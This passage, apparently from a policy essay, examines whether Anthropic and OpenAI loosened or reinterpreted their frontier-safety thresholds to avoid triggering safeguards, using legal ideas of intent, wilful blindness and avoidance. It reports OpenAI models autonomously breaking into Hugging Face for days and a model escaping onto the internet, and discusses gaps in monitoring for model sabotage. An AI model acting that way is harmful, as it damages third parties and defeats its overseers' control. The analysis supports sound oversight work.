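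Anthropic's handling of Opus 4 itself is evidence against deliberate evasion. The company had not established that the model was over the threshold for biological weapons, but it applied ASL-3 protections as a "precautionary and provisional" step because it could not clearly rule out the danger. Its policy required this when the company could not show that a model was below a threshold, but the company still had to admit that it couldn't. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company's modelling suggested a user might be able to make something like Covid or a more dangerous flu, as Obsolete recounts. A company determined to avoid triggering the threshold could easily have used the uncertain results as an excuse. The evidence from May 2025 is therefore mixed, because Anthropic accepted the ASL-3 requirements without waiting for proof that the model was over the threshold,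 but had first loosened part of them.

### The AI research threshold in 2026

Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research more than any other.

| Date | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Lower threshold: a model can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Upper threshold: a model can dramatically accelerate the growth of Effective Compute |
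| 24 February 2026 | One threshold: a model can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into one |
| 8 July 2026 | Models can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of progress has doubled or is expected to, plausibly because of AI |

The February change, part of the complete rewrite known as version 3.0, removed the lower threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that this also ended the requirement for an "affirmative case" for a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job. That document would have shown how Anthropic had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy only recommends something similar to the industry as a whole.

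The company removed the threshold just after finding it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached it. In that month's staff survey about almost the same ability, five of the 16 employees did not at first answer "unlikely".

Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite went well beyond this threshold. It argued that the danger from AI depends on what every leading developer does, and that if it stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. It therefore moved its most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry and dropped the implied promise to pause if it could not keep the risk acceptable.

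Williams and Freund were critical at first, because they thought that without the promise to pause, Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use its example as an excuse. They came to see the change more favourably. The old policy had always contained an escape clause. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. The 2024 version was broader, and allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund doubted that the company would ever have paused, and preferred it to admit this rather than make a promise it wouldn't keep. They also noted that Anthropic had kept all its existing safeguards and promised regular reports on the overall risk, including from some internal models.

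Their defence justifies dropping the pause better than it justifies dropping the lower threshold. Anthropic could have stopped promising to pause and still announced when a model could do an entry-level researcher's job.

Two further revisions changed how the remaining threshold works. In April 2026, Anthropic revised how it judged whether progress had doubled. It described the update as mostly clarification, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" intended to reflect what it had meant all along. The July revision addressed whether AI tools would cross the threshold if they only offset a slowdown. Suppose that AI progress normally multiplies Effective Compute by 9 each year, and that a chip shortage would cut this to 3, but AI tools keep it at 9. Because 9 is 3 × 3, the tools have produced two years of the slower progress in one. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold,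 because the overall pace had not increased and might not increase in future.

That fits the February wording, which used the historical pace as its baseline. But it misses a danger, since the pace could jump as soon as the shortage ended. The current wording is also demanding in another way, because progress must be twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. If the expected pace is 9-fold growth a year, doubling it means two years' growth in one, or 81-fold. But if the fastest earlier period ran at 12-fold a year, crossing the threshold requires 144-fold growth in a year.

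Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold despite these revisions. The announcement is strong evidence against the idea that the company rewrote the threshold to avoid ever declaring it crossed. It is weaker evidence about the February rewrite, which had already made the consequences of crossing less burdensome. Under the current policy, a crossing leads mainly to security projects, closer monitoring inside the company and outside review of its risk reports. Anthropic promises to delay its work only in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

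### GPT-5.3-Codex and long-range autonomy

Anthropic mostly changed its rules by publishing new ones. OpenAI's best-known dispute was about what an existing rule meant.

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as High for cybersecurity, its first launch with that rating. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model was the first to pass the preset scores on all three of the company's hacking tests. In the most realistic test, a set of simulated attacks on whole networks, it succeeded in 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI considered such results necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, so it could not be certain that the model was over the threshold. It applied the rating as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model was over.

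The rating required safeguards against both misuse by customers and misbehaviour by the model itself, such as sabotage or deception during large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI described extensive protections against misuse, including automated monitors and identity checks for customers who often used the model's riskier hacking abilities. It described fewer protections against misbehaviour. It monitored the model's internal use only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on such safeguards.

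OpenAI explained the gap in a note near the end of the system card. It had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that every model rated High for cybersecurity needed protection against misbehaviour before internal use. OpenAI said it had meant to require this only if High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, and it promised to clarify the framework's wording in later versions.

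The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's SB 53, which had taken effect five weeks earlier. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, that its tests had not shown long-range autonomy, and that its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also argued that OpenAI could not show the model lacked autonomy when an earlier, weaker model had already led the world on tests of autonomous work.

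OpenAI's reading has some merit. A model that can hack but loses track of a long task is less able to sabotage a company's research or copy itself outside the company. OpenAI also published its interpretation in the same document as the rating, so critics could find it within days.

But OpenAI's reading of the threshold depended on the model's autonomy. The company admitted that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench. The evidence in the system card was mixed. The model completed none of the long, multi-stage attacks that the security company Irregular gave it. But OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in its own network tests, and CAISI, a US government testing centre, found that the model was still making new discoveries after tens of hours of analysis.

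OpenAI also applied two standards of proof to one model. It imposed safeguards for hacking because it could not rule out the High level, but omitted them for autonomy because it had no evidence that the model had reached the relevant level, even though its tests were poor. If OpenAI had applied the stricter hacking standard to autonomy, it would probably have had to add the missing safeguards. It may have had a reason for the difference, but it did not state one in the system card.

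No ruling or enforcement action in the dispute appears to have become public by early December 2026. Penalties under SB 53 could have reached millions of dollars, according to Nolan, but the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. OpenAI could try to rely on the Act's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

Since May 2026, OpenAI's official framework in California has been the separate Frontier Governance Framework. According to OpenAI's announcement (2026), the company keeps internal practices that go beyond current law in the Preparedness Framework. This split may encourage OpenAI to promise more than the law requires. It also makes it harder to argue that OpenAI broke the law if it breaks a promise found only in the Preparedness Framework.

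### The Critical question after the Hugging Face incident

Two models took part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face: GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently released with a High rating, and a more capable internal prototype. The question was now whether either model had reached Critical, the level at which the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards.

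A model meets the definition of Critical if, without human help, it can exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened systems, or carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, asked several outsiders whether the internal model met it. Calvin thought the model looked "awfully like" a Critical one. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, also thought a plain reading of the definition covered the incident, since the models had worked alone over a weekend, tried different lines of attack and combined several unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

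Johnston also saw how OpenAI could disagree. The flaws in the incident might not have covered every severity level, and OpenAI could require a more serious kind, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system. One incident is also weak evidence about "many" systems. The wording about novel attacks fits the facts better, because it doesn't require a particular number or severity of flaws, but OpenAI could still dispute whether the targets were hardened or the strategy was new. When a definition has this many loose words, a developer can reach almost any conclusion about a borderline model without saying anything false.

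OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. In an update on 28 July 2026, it said it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype, which it had never intended to release, and would take its finished review to the Safety Advisory Group. Deactivating the prototype removed much of the practical reason for rating it, but the rating still mattered for Sol, which customers were using, and for any later model built with the same methods.

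On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company had assessed its previous models, including Sol, as High, not Critical. It didn't name the prototype. On 1 September, OpenAI described Astra as the first model it had designated Critical, so it had not given the prototype that rating by then. OpenAI doesn't appear to have publicly explained why the prototype fell short or said whether it ever completed an assessment.

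The incident also reopened the February dispute, in which OpenAI had argued that protection against a model's misbehaviour became necessary only with long-range autonomy. Nolan reports that the models in July operated independently for days, and Johnston asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI later explained that its monitoring at the time concentrated on internal use and the largest training runs, and did not cover all other activity in which models had tools. It could answer Johnston that the framework required safeguards for large-scale internal use, and that a test is not such use. That answer may be correct, but it would add a second narrow reading to the one from February, and together they would exclude the activity that caused the harm.

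### Astra

OpenAI moved much faster with Astra. Its staff concluded on the evening of 6 August that they could not rule out a Critical rating, and the company announced this the next day. It paused any work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and arranged for government agencies and safety organisations to test the model. OpenAI made the Critical rating final on 1 September and also judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release.

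The rating had drawbacks for legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted that limits on Astra's hacking abilities would also prevent some security work by businesses and government agencies. OpenAI still had specialists test Astra against the kinds of hardened target named in the definition. A company determined to avoid a Critical rating could instead have used any of the arguments available for the prototype.

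It is less clear whether OpenAI halted development. It kept training on a smaller scale during August, and on 28 August, four days before it announced the final rating, it restarted its largest training run, intended for future versions of Astra. On a strict reading, OpenAI had to stop all development of Astra as soon as it had reason to think the model was Critical. On a looser reading, it had to stop only once it made the final determination, and by then it had put new requirements in place. The looser reading would be dangerous because a developer could delay the determination to keep training. OpenAI had at least imposed strict controls and borne much of the expense before it reached its conclusion.

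The framework also required OpenAI to halt until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, so OpenAI had not yet written that standard. Within a few weeks, it set the standard and found that Astra met it. Some of the results were impressive. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for Sol. But OpenAI had not published a required figure beforehand, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would also have accepted 85%. Anthropic's promise to define each level in advance, which it has since abandoned, was meant to prevent this problem.

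*OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, finds the same gap across the industry. Its author looked for frameworks that stated what must be true before a company resumes paused work, and found mostly phrases such as "reduced to an acceptable level". The main exception was weight theft, for which the research institute RAND has defined five levels of security. The post also mentions Alaga and Schuett's proposal to set a higher bar for resuming work than for pausing it, but this too does not specify what would be adequate for each dangerous ability.

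OpenAI was still assessing Astra when it announced that it would rewrite its framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The timing looks bad, but the company planned to widen the framework's scope, and it rated Astra Critical under the old definition.

### Telling a correction from an evasion

To judge whether a rule change is deliberate evasion, it helps to know how close the model was to the threshold, whether the change made the rule stricter or looser, whether the developer announced it before knowing the test results, and who approved it.

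Timing is the easiest evidence to check and also the easiest to overrate. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, never more than 43 days apart, so any model it released in that period would have come within about six weeks of a revision, whatever the company's motives. A change close to a release matters more when it affects a rule the next model has to meet, as the security change did in May 2025. Even then, the developer may be able to show that it began work on the change long before it knew what the model could do.

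If a developer's mistakes were as likely to be too strict as too loose, the chance that five corrections in a row would all loosen the rules would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. But companies may deliberately start with cautious rules, and should then expect to relax some of them as they learn more, so counting the changes in each direction is not enough. Where a change applies also matters. Adding a strict threshold for abilities that no model will have for years costs a developer nothing today, while loosening the threshold that its next model is about to cross saves money at once. The threshold for state weapons programmes that Anthropic added in March 2025 is therefore weaker evidence of good faith than its decision to apply ASL-3 protections to Opus 4.

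A developer that announces a rule change before it has seen a model's scores can't fit the rule to them. OpenAI published its note on GPT-5.3-Codex in the same document as the High rating that triggered the disputed duty, so the note gave no advance notice. Anthropic may also give no notice, because its procedure only requires it to publish a new version of its policy by the date the version takes effect. A better rule would apply changes only to models that the developer has not yet begun to test. If a mistake in the old rule is too serious to leave in place, the developer can publish the result under both versions. For example, OpenAI could have reported in February that GPT-5.3-Codex needed the extra safeguards under the broader reading but not under the one it preferred, which would have shown readers that the requirement depended on the interpretation.

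An evasive change is harder to make if it needs approval from someone with less to gain from a launch. Anthropic requires its board to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In April 2026 it also gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. How well these checks work depends on the people who carry them out. Obsolete pointed out in May 2025 that the company had expected the Trust to appoint three of its five directors by November 2024, but the company's website still listed only four directors in total.

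A narrow reading can avoid this kind of approval. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy, so an interpretation may never go to the board, even if it has the same effect as an amendment. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group confirmed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The same group advises the company's leaders on whether a model is safe enough to release, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A developer could close this gap by requiring the same notice and approval for any interpretation that removes a safeguard as for a change to the rule.

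How a developer applies its new reading to later models is also evidence of whether that reading is sincere. In February, OpenAI said that protection against misbehaviour became necessary once a model with High cyber capability could work alone for long periods. The July incident showed that its models could do so, and in August the company required monitoring of all tests and reinforcement learning with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. This is consistent with a sincere reading of the rule, but the evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had checked its newer models for long-range autonomy, and added the monitoring, before the incident forced it to.

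## What it means for a developer to intend evasion

Whether a developer is sincere in how it reads its own rule or chooses a test depends on what the people who made that choice knew and wanted. Lawyers have long classified states of mind, for example to distinguish an accidental death from a murder, and their categories fit the choice of a weak test quite well.

### Four grades of fault

The Model Penal Code, a template for US state criminal laws, replaces vague older terms such as "maliciously" with four mental states. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* lists them from most to least blameworthy: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence.

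Suppose a team has to find out whether a model can break into computer networks. It can run live exercises, in which the model attacks a practice network, or give the model a multiple-choice quiz. The team picks the quiz, although the quiz catches 30% of dangerous models and the live exercises catch 90%.

| Grade | Meaning | The team that picks the quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The result is the person's aim | Wants to avoid triggering the threshold, and picks the quiz because it is weaker |
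| Knowledge | The person is practically certain of the result, but it is not the aim | Wants to save money, and knows that the quiz is much less likely to catch a dangerous model |
| Recklessness | The person sees a serious risk and takes it without a good reason | Suspects that the quiz is weak, but uses it without checking in order to save an afternoon |
| Negligence | The person fails to see a serious risk that a reasonable person would have seen | Never wonders whether the quiz is weak, although any competent tester would |

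A team may also not be at fault. If the quiz and the live exercises had given matching results for the last five models, the team had a decent reason to trust the quiz, even if its result for the sixth was wrong.

Only the team whose purpose is to avoid the threshold meets the reason condition for evasion. The team that knows the quiz is weak but uses it to save money comes close, and whether it "intends" the result depends on the definition. The Model Penal Code, as extracted by UMKC School of Law, defines "intentionally" as purposely. A model criminal code published by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) defines it as either purposely or knowingly. A law against "intentional" evasion would therefore cover the money-saving team only under the USIP definition.

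Recklessness depends on the team's reasons as well as the size of the risk. A team could be justified in starting with the quiz if live exercises might let the model escape onto the internet, as happened to OpenAI in 2026, but not if it only wanted to save an afternoon.

One person can also have different states of mind about different facts. The New Jersey Revised Statutes' *General requirements of culpability* (2022), which follow the Model Penal Code, apply the fault requirement separately to each material element of an offence. A manager who thinks the threshold is silly and the model harmless may pick the quiz only to avoid paperwork. That manager acts with the purpose of avoiding the threshold, but is at most negligent or reckless about the danger. If the model is in fact dangerous, the choice is still evasion, though most people would blame this manager less than one who knew that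 the model could shut down a power grid.

### Deliberately not knowing

Suppose an engineer offers to run the live exercises overnight at almost no cost. The manager suspects that the model would do well and turns the offer down to avoid seeing the result. The manager doesn't know that the model is over the threshold, but only because they chose not to find out.

Lawyers call this wilful blindness or conscious avoidance, and courts often treat it as a form of knowledge. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, approved an instruction that jurors could infer knowledge if a defendant had consciously avoided learning about a legal duty.

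Wilful blindness is unusually useful to an AI developer because a developer that refuses to test its model never triggers the threshold. It can therefore avoid the duty that the threshold imposes as well as the blame, whereas a smuggler who refuses to look inside a suitcase is still carrying the drugs.

Every staged protocol leaves some tests unrun, so a gap in a developer's knowledge is not enough to show wilful blindness. The manager in the example suspected the answer, could have had it by morning, and refused to find out because of what it might be. If the exercises had cost $1 million and taken three months, the same refusal would be much weaker evidence.

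### Mixed motives

As with the manager who dropped the tools, a common approach to mixed motives is to ask whether the developer would have made the same choice without the motive to evade. Suppose the quiz is $300,000 cheaper than the live exercises, but the exercises would give the developer security information it values at $400,000. On those figures alone, the developer would run the exercises.

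Suppose triggering the threshold would cost $10 million in safeguards and delay, and staff think there is a 50% chance that the model is over it. If the model is over it, the exercises are 60 percentage points more likely than the quiz to trigger the threshold. Choosing the quiz therefore saves an expected 0.5 × 0.6 × $10 million = $3 million. If the developer picks the quiz because of this saving and would not have picked it otherwise, the choice is evasion. If the security information had been worth only $200,000, the developer would have picked the quiz for the ordinary saving alone.

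This approach is lenient toward a developer that had two reasons for choosing the quiz, either of which would have been enough. Even if the developer was eager to avoid the threshold and would have paid extra for the quiz, it escapes blame because the quiz happened to be cheaper. The opposite approach, finding evasion whenever avoidance played any part, would catch almost every developer, because staff know that triggering the threshold is expensive and can't help considering it.

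A developer may avoid live exercises for an innocent reason, such as saving money. A regulator can sometimes test this by offering to pay for the exercises and supply the staff. A developer concerned only about cost should accept, so a refusal suggests that it has another reason.

### How a company can intend something

Intent is easiest to attribute to a company when a senior person has it. If the chief executive approves the quiz to avoid a delay, few people would deny that the company intended to avoid the threshold. English courts traditionally looked for a company's state of mind in the few people who acted as its "directing mind and will", but US federal courts can attribute to a company the acts and knowledge of any employee doing their job.

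The difference matters for AI testing because senior people usually approve conclusions that others have prepared. An engineer might pick the quiz to please a manager and never explain why, and the chief executive might then approve a report that looks honest. Under the traditional English approach, the company probably has no intention to evade, but under the American approach, the engineer's intention can count as the company's.

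A company may also have no single employee who understands what it is doing. The Bank of New England case is the best-known attempt to address this problem. Between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer, James McDonough, made 31 cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. Each time, he handed one teller several cheques for less than $10,000 each and received the cash in a lump sum. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, but the bank reported none of these until it received a grand jury subpoena.

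The trial judge told jurors to add up what the employees knew, so that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second another part and a third the rest, the bank knew all of it. The First Circuit held that this instruction was "not only proper but necessary", because large companies divide knowledge among their staff. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts but acquitted McDonough and the two head tellers charged with helping.

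An AI developer can divide its knowledge in the same way. One employee knows that the quiz doesn't let the model run code. Another knows that the previous model did three times as well when it could. A third knows that the new model scored just below the trigger on the quiz. Together they know that the low score is unreliable, but none of them knows it alone.

The bank objected that pooling knowledge would let a jury convict it for a poor communications network, which is negligence at most. The objection has some merit, because adding up what three people know can't produce a purpose that none of them had. The trial judge partly met it by requiring more than pooled knowledge to find wilfulness. Jurors had to find either that an employee had wilfully failed to file or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference". They had to consider how the bank had informed its staff of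 the law, checked their compliance and responded to warnings.

The case is also a less clear example of collective fault than its reputation suggests. A former teller testified that one head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once deliberately filed no report because McDonough was "a good customer". The jurors could have relied on that evidence or on the bank's indifference, and the verdict doesn't show which. According to Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026), the case is widely credited with establishing the collective knowledge doctrine, which has appeared only sporadically since.

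Incentives can weaken a protocol even if nobody plans it. Suppose a company starts with ten test designs, five that catch 90% of dangerous models and five that catch 30%. After each release it drops every design that triggered, because managers blame the delays on false alarms. If the models really are dangerous, an average of 0.5 strong designs and 3.5 weak ones will remain after one release, and 0.05 and 2.45 after two, so weak designs will make up 98% of what is left. The company ends up with the same tests it would have kept if it were trying to evade the threshold, though each manager may have sincerely believed the alarms were false.

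A pattern of dropping tests that raise alarms shouldn't be called purposeful, at least until someone notices it. If staff warn the company's leaders that the alarms were probably genuine, and the leaders keep dropping those tests, they can fairly be called indifferent. The standard in the bank case suits AI developers because it depends on how a company responds to such warnings and doesn't require evidence of a plan.

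### Splitting cash deposits

In US banking law, the offence of structuring depends on purpose. Anyone may deposit $9,500 in cash, but since 1986 it has been illegal to split a larger transaction to evade the bank's duty to report it.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino, and he returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. A casino official told him that the casino had to report large cash payments but could take a cashier's cheque. The official then lent him a limousine and an employee to visit nearby banks. The banks also had to report large cash transactions, so Ratzlaf bought cheques for $9,500 each at different banks and used them to pay off $76,000 of the debt.

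Ratzlaf admitted trying to avoid the reports, but the Court overturned his conviction by five votes to four. The penalty applied only to people who "willfully" broke the law, and the majority held that the government had to prove Ratzlaf knew that splitting the transactions was itself illegal. Justice Ginsburg pointed out in her opinion that people can have less sinister reasons for splitting deposits, such as fear that a bank's report will lead to a burglary. She also cited an 1873 decision in which the Court saw nothing illegal in paying a $20 debt with two $10 cheques to avoid a two-cent stamp tax.

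Justice Blackmun replied in dissent that the purpose of avoiding a report was enough. He argued that anyone who splits cash for that purpose already knows the government regulates such transactions and can't plausibly claim surprise. According to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033 Structuring*, a lower court had taken a middle position, accepting either actual knowledge of the legal duty or reckless disregard of it.

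A manager who picks the quiz to avoid a threshold may be in Ratzlaf's position. The manager knows about the threshold but may not know of any duty not to avoid it, because safety frameworks rarely forbid evasion explicitly. Blackmun's view seems to fit better here, because AI companies write their own frameworks and employ people to interpret them, whereas Ratzlaf had to learn the reporting rules from a casino official and the banks.

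Congress responded to the decision by removing the word "willfully" from the structuring law. The government now has to show that a person split transactions, knew that banks had to report amounts over $10,000, and meant to evade the report. The money can come from a legal source.

*Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a review by TIGTA, the inspector general for US tax administration, describes how tax investigators then seized bank accounts mainly because of the pattern of deposits and withdrawals. TIGTA examined a random sample of seizures from 2012 to 2014. Among the 278 cases in which it could tell where the money came from, 252, or 91%, involved legal money. In 231 of those 252 cases, the investigators had established no tax violation, but the government kept $17.1 million.

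TIGTA also reviewed interviews with the owners in 229 cases, of which 210 took place after the seizure. In 141 cases, the owner knew that large cash transactions required some kind of form and admitted deliberately staying under $10,000. In 39 cases, the owner acknowledged wanting to keep transactions from the government. Owners in 54 cases gave reasonable explanations, such as limits in an insurance policy, but TIGTA found no evidence that investigators had considered the explanations in 43 of those cases.

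The Internal Revenue Service replied, correctly, that the law did not require the money to come from an illegal source. But it had stopped most seizures of money from legal sources in October 2014, and it later wrote to about 1,860 owners explaining how to ask for their money back.

Many of these owners did mean to avoid a report, but TIGTA could connect only 47 of the 278 cases (17%) to another crime or a tax violation. Deliberate avoidance was therefore a poor guide to the wrongdoing that the reports were supposed to reveal. An AI law that punished purpose alone could fail in the same way, by catching a small company that trims a test to avoid paperwork on a harmless model.

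### Avoidance devices in mergers

US merger law also depends on purpose, but purpose alone is never enough. The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act requires companies to notify the antitrust agencies before an acquisition above a certain size and wait for a review. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions or devices for avoidance* (2010), known as rule 801.90, requires officials to disregard any device used for the purpose of avoiding this duty and to apply the Act to the substance of the deal.

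Toshiba's sale of its medical business to Canon in 2016 is an example. Toshiba needed to record the proceeds by 31 March, which was too soon for a review. It therefore sold all the voting shares to a company created for the purpose for $900, and sold Canon one non-voting share, with options to acquire control later, for about $6 billion. Neither sale needed a notification on its own. Canon took control in December, after notifying the agencies and receiving clearance. The agencies treated the business as Canon's from March, and in 2019 each company agreed to pay $2.5 million.

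Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff explained that a legitimate overall purpose is no defence. They ask whether the benefit that motivated the structure came from avoiding or delaying the notification. Toshiba had a legitimate reason to want the money quickly, but it got it quickly only because the companies delayed the notification. Seeking a tax saving unrelated to the notification would not have made the structure an avoidance device.

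This question helps when a developer has mixed motives. If the quiz saves $300,000 in equipment, that benefit has nothing to do with the threshold. An earlier launch is harder to classify. If the developer launches two weeks sooner because the quiz is quicker to set up, the benefit comes from using a quicker test. But if it launches four months sooner because the results didn't trigger the threshold and it had no safeguards to build, the benefit comes from avoiding the threshold, even if wanting to launch early is respectable.

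The merger rule is lenient toward companies whose deals really are below the threshold. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) argues that pricing a deal just under the threshold does not break rule 801.90, even if the companies do it expressly to avoid a notification. The FTC staff take the same view of a buyer who deliberately buys less than the threshold amount of shares, because the substance of that deal is also below the threshold.

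Under such a rule for AI, a regulator that found that the developer meant to avoid the threshold would disregard the quiz and ask what a proper test would have shown. If the model was below the threshold, the developer would have broken no rule. This would protect the small company with the harmless model, which a rule like the structuring law would punish.

It can be hard to decide what the substance of a deal is. In December 2025 Nvidia paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the chip technology of a smaller company, Groq, and hired many of its key staff. Neither a non-exclusive licence nor hiring requires a notification. In March 2026 two US senators suggested that the deal might be a device for avoiding notification. The law firm HSF Kramer disagrees, because the deal had real economic effects and Groq stayed in business, free to license the technology to others.

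One warning sign the law firm draws from past cases is a structure that changes after clearance, as Toshiba's did. An AI developer does something similar if it removes a model's web search before a test and restores it the week after.

### Fault standards in AI law

The EU's AI Act covers a wider range of fault than either of these US rules. *Article 101* lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model that "intentionally or negligently" breaks the Act. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same standard applies to supplying misleading information and to refusing the Commission access to a model for evaluation.

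The Commission can therefore fine a company if its choice of the quiz broke the Act and a careful provider would have known not to make that choice. It doesn't have to prove that the team picked the quiz to avoid a threshold. Motive could still affect the amount, because the Commission must consider the gravity of the infringement and might reasonably treat a deliberate one as more serious. A developer that acted neither intentionally nor negligently can't be fined, however badly its test failed.

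California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) deals with state of mind only in its exception for false statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose a developer announces, based on the quiz, that its model is below the threshold. If it sincerely believed this but had ignored obvious flaws in the quiz, it acted in good faith but unreasonably, and the exception doesn't protect it. The exception also doesn't protect a developer that had reasonable-looking evidence but privately believed the opposite.

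The exception does not cover the developer's separate duty to comply with its own framework. If the developer promises live exercises in its framework but runs only the quiz, good faith doesn't excuse the breach, though it may excuse an honest and reasonable statement that the developer had complied. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments to the bill added the exception and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

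SB 53 can also make a developer's motive relevant when it changes its framework. A large developer that makes a material change must publish a justification within 30 days. If the published reason is a pretext, the justification may be a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. To show this, a regulator would need evidence of the real reason.

### Should intent decide?

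The case for judging developers by their intent runs roughly as follows:

1. To accuse a developer of deliberate evasion is to blame it, and a heavy penalty expresses the same blame.
2. People deserve blame for what they choose or carelessly risk, but not for bad luck.
3. Testing is an immature science, so careful developers will sometimes miss a dangerous model.
4. A rule that ignored intent would punish some of these developers as if they had cheated.
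5. Blame and heavy penalties should therefore depend on intent.

The claim about honest mistakes is well supported. When OpenAI tested o3's knowledge of virology, for instance, nobody had yet published the recommended harder format. Punishing such mistakes would also give developers a reason to test or publish less. But reckless or negligent developers are at fault too, so the argument shows only that fairness requires some degree of fault, which may be much less than an intent to evade. The EU standard already meets that requirement.

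The case against relying on intent starts from the purpose of thresholds:

1. Thresholds exist so that dangerous models receive safeguards.
2. A model that slips under a threshold is equally dangerous whether its developer cheated or made a mistake.
3. The developer controls most of the evidence about its motives and can avoid creating more.
4. If nobody can demand a better test or stronger safeguards without proof of motive, dangerous models will go without them.
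5. Those demands should therefore depend on the protocol and its results.

Defenders of an intent test can reply that regulators may infer motives from patterns of conduct, but the cash seizures show how such inferences can go wrong. A better reply is that developers can evade any fixed standard, so regulators need a rule about purpose to catch protocols that satisfy the standard only on paper, much as merger officials use rule 801.90.

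The two arguments are compatible, because one is about what a developer deserves and the other is about what should happen to its model. A regulator could require a new test from every developer that used the quiz and reserve its heaviest fines for those that chose it to avoid a threshold. People would still disagree about how harshly to treat developers that were merely careless.

### Identical protocols, opposite motives

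Suppose two developers each have a model over the threshold, and both use the quiz with the same questions and cutoff. The first chose it because an expert sincerely recommended it. The second had an internal forecast that live exercises would trigger the threshold. Both models pass, and the developers publish identical reports.

Each protocol had a 70% chance of missing the model, and the two models put the public in equal danger. If a regulator acted only against the second developer, the first developer's model would stay in use without safeguards. Both models need a new test, which a regulator can order without knowing either company's motives.

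Motive does help predict what each developer will do next. If they are told that the quiz is weak, the first developer should switch to the live exercises, while the second may look for another weak test. If each then builds four more models over the threshold, a developer using the live exercises can expect to miss 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 of them, while one that keeps finding tests as weak as the quiz can expect to miss 4 × 0.7 = 2.8. A regulator therefore has a reason, apart from blame, to supervise the second developer more closely.

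In the converse case, a cynical developer uses a sound protocol. Its executives want to avoid the threshold and choose the live exercises because they wrongly believe the model will do badly on them. The exercises catch 90% of dangerous models, including this one, so the developer has to build the safeguards. A test of intent alone would condemn this developer and clear the honest one that used the quiz, even though only the cynical developer's model gets safeguards.

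This is a failed attempt at evasion, because the choice did not lower the chance of triggering the threshold. The structuring law covers attempts. In 87 of 235 seizure files TIGTA reviewed, banks had added up a customer's same-day transactions and filed the report anyway, generally without the customer's knowledge. A rule modelled on merger law would leave the cynical developer alone as long as it carried out the duties the test triggered. That seems right for the model it has just tested, but a regulator that learned of the executives' reasoning should look closely at the test they choose for the next model.

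## Evidence about developers' motives

A regulator has to tell a cynical developer from a sincere one before it can supervise the cynical one more closely. Their test reports may be identical, so the regulator has to look at what each company said, when it acted, and what its staff wrote and remember.

### What outsiders have and what they lack

| Evidence | What it can show | What outsiders have on AI developers in late 2026 |
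|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Evasion would have paid | Plenty, since the duties and many of their costs are public |
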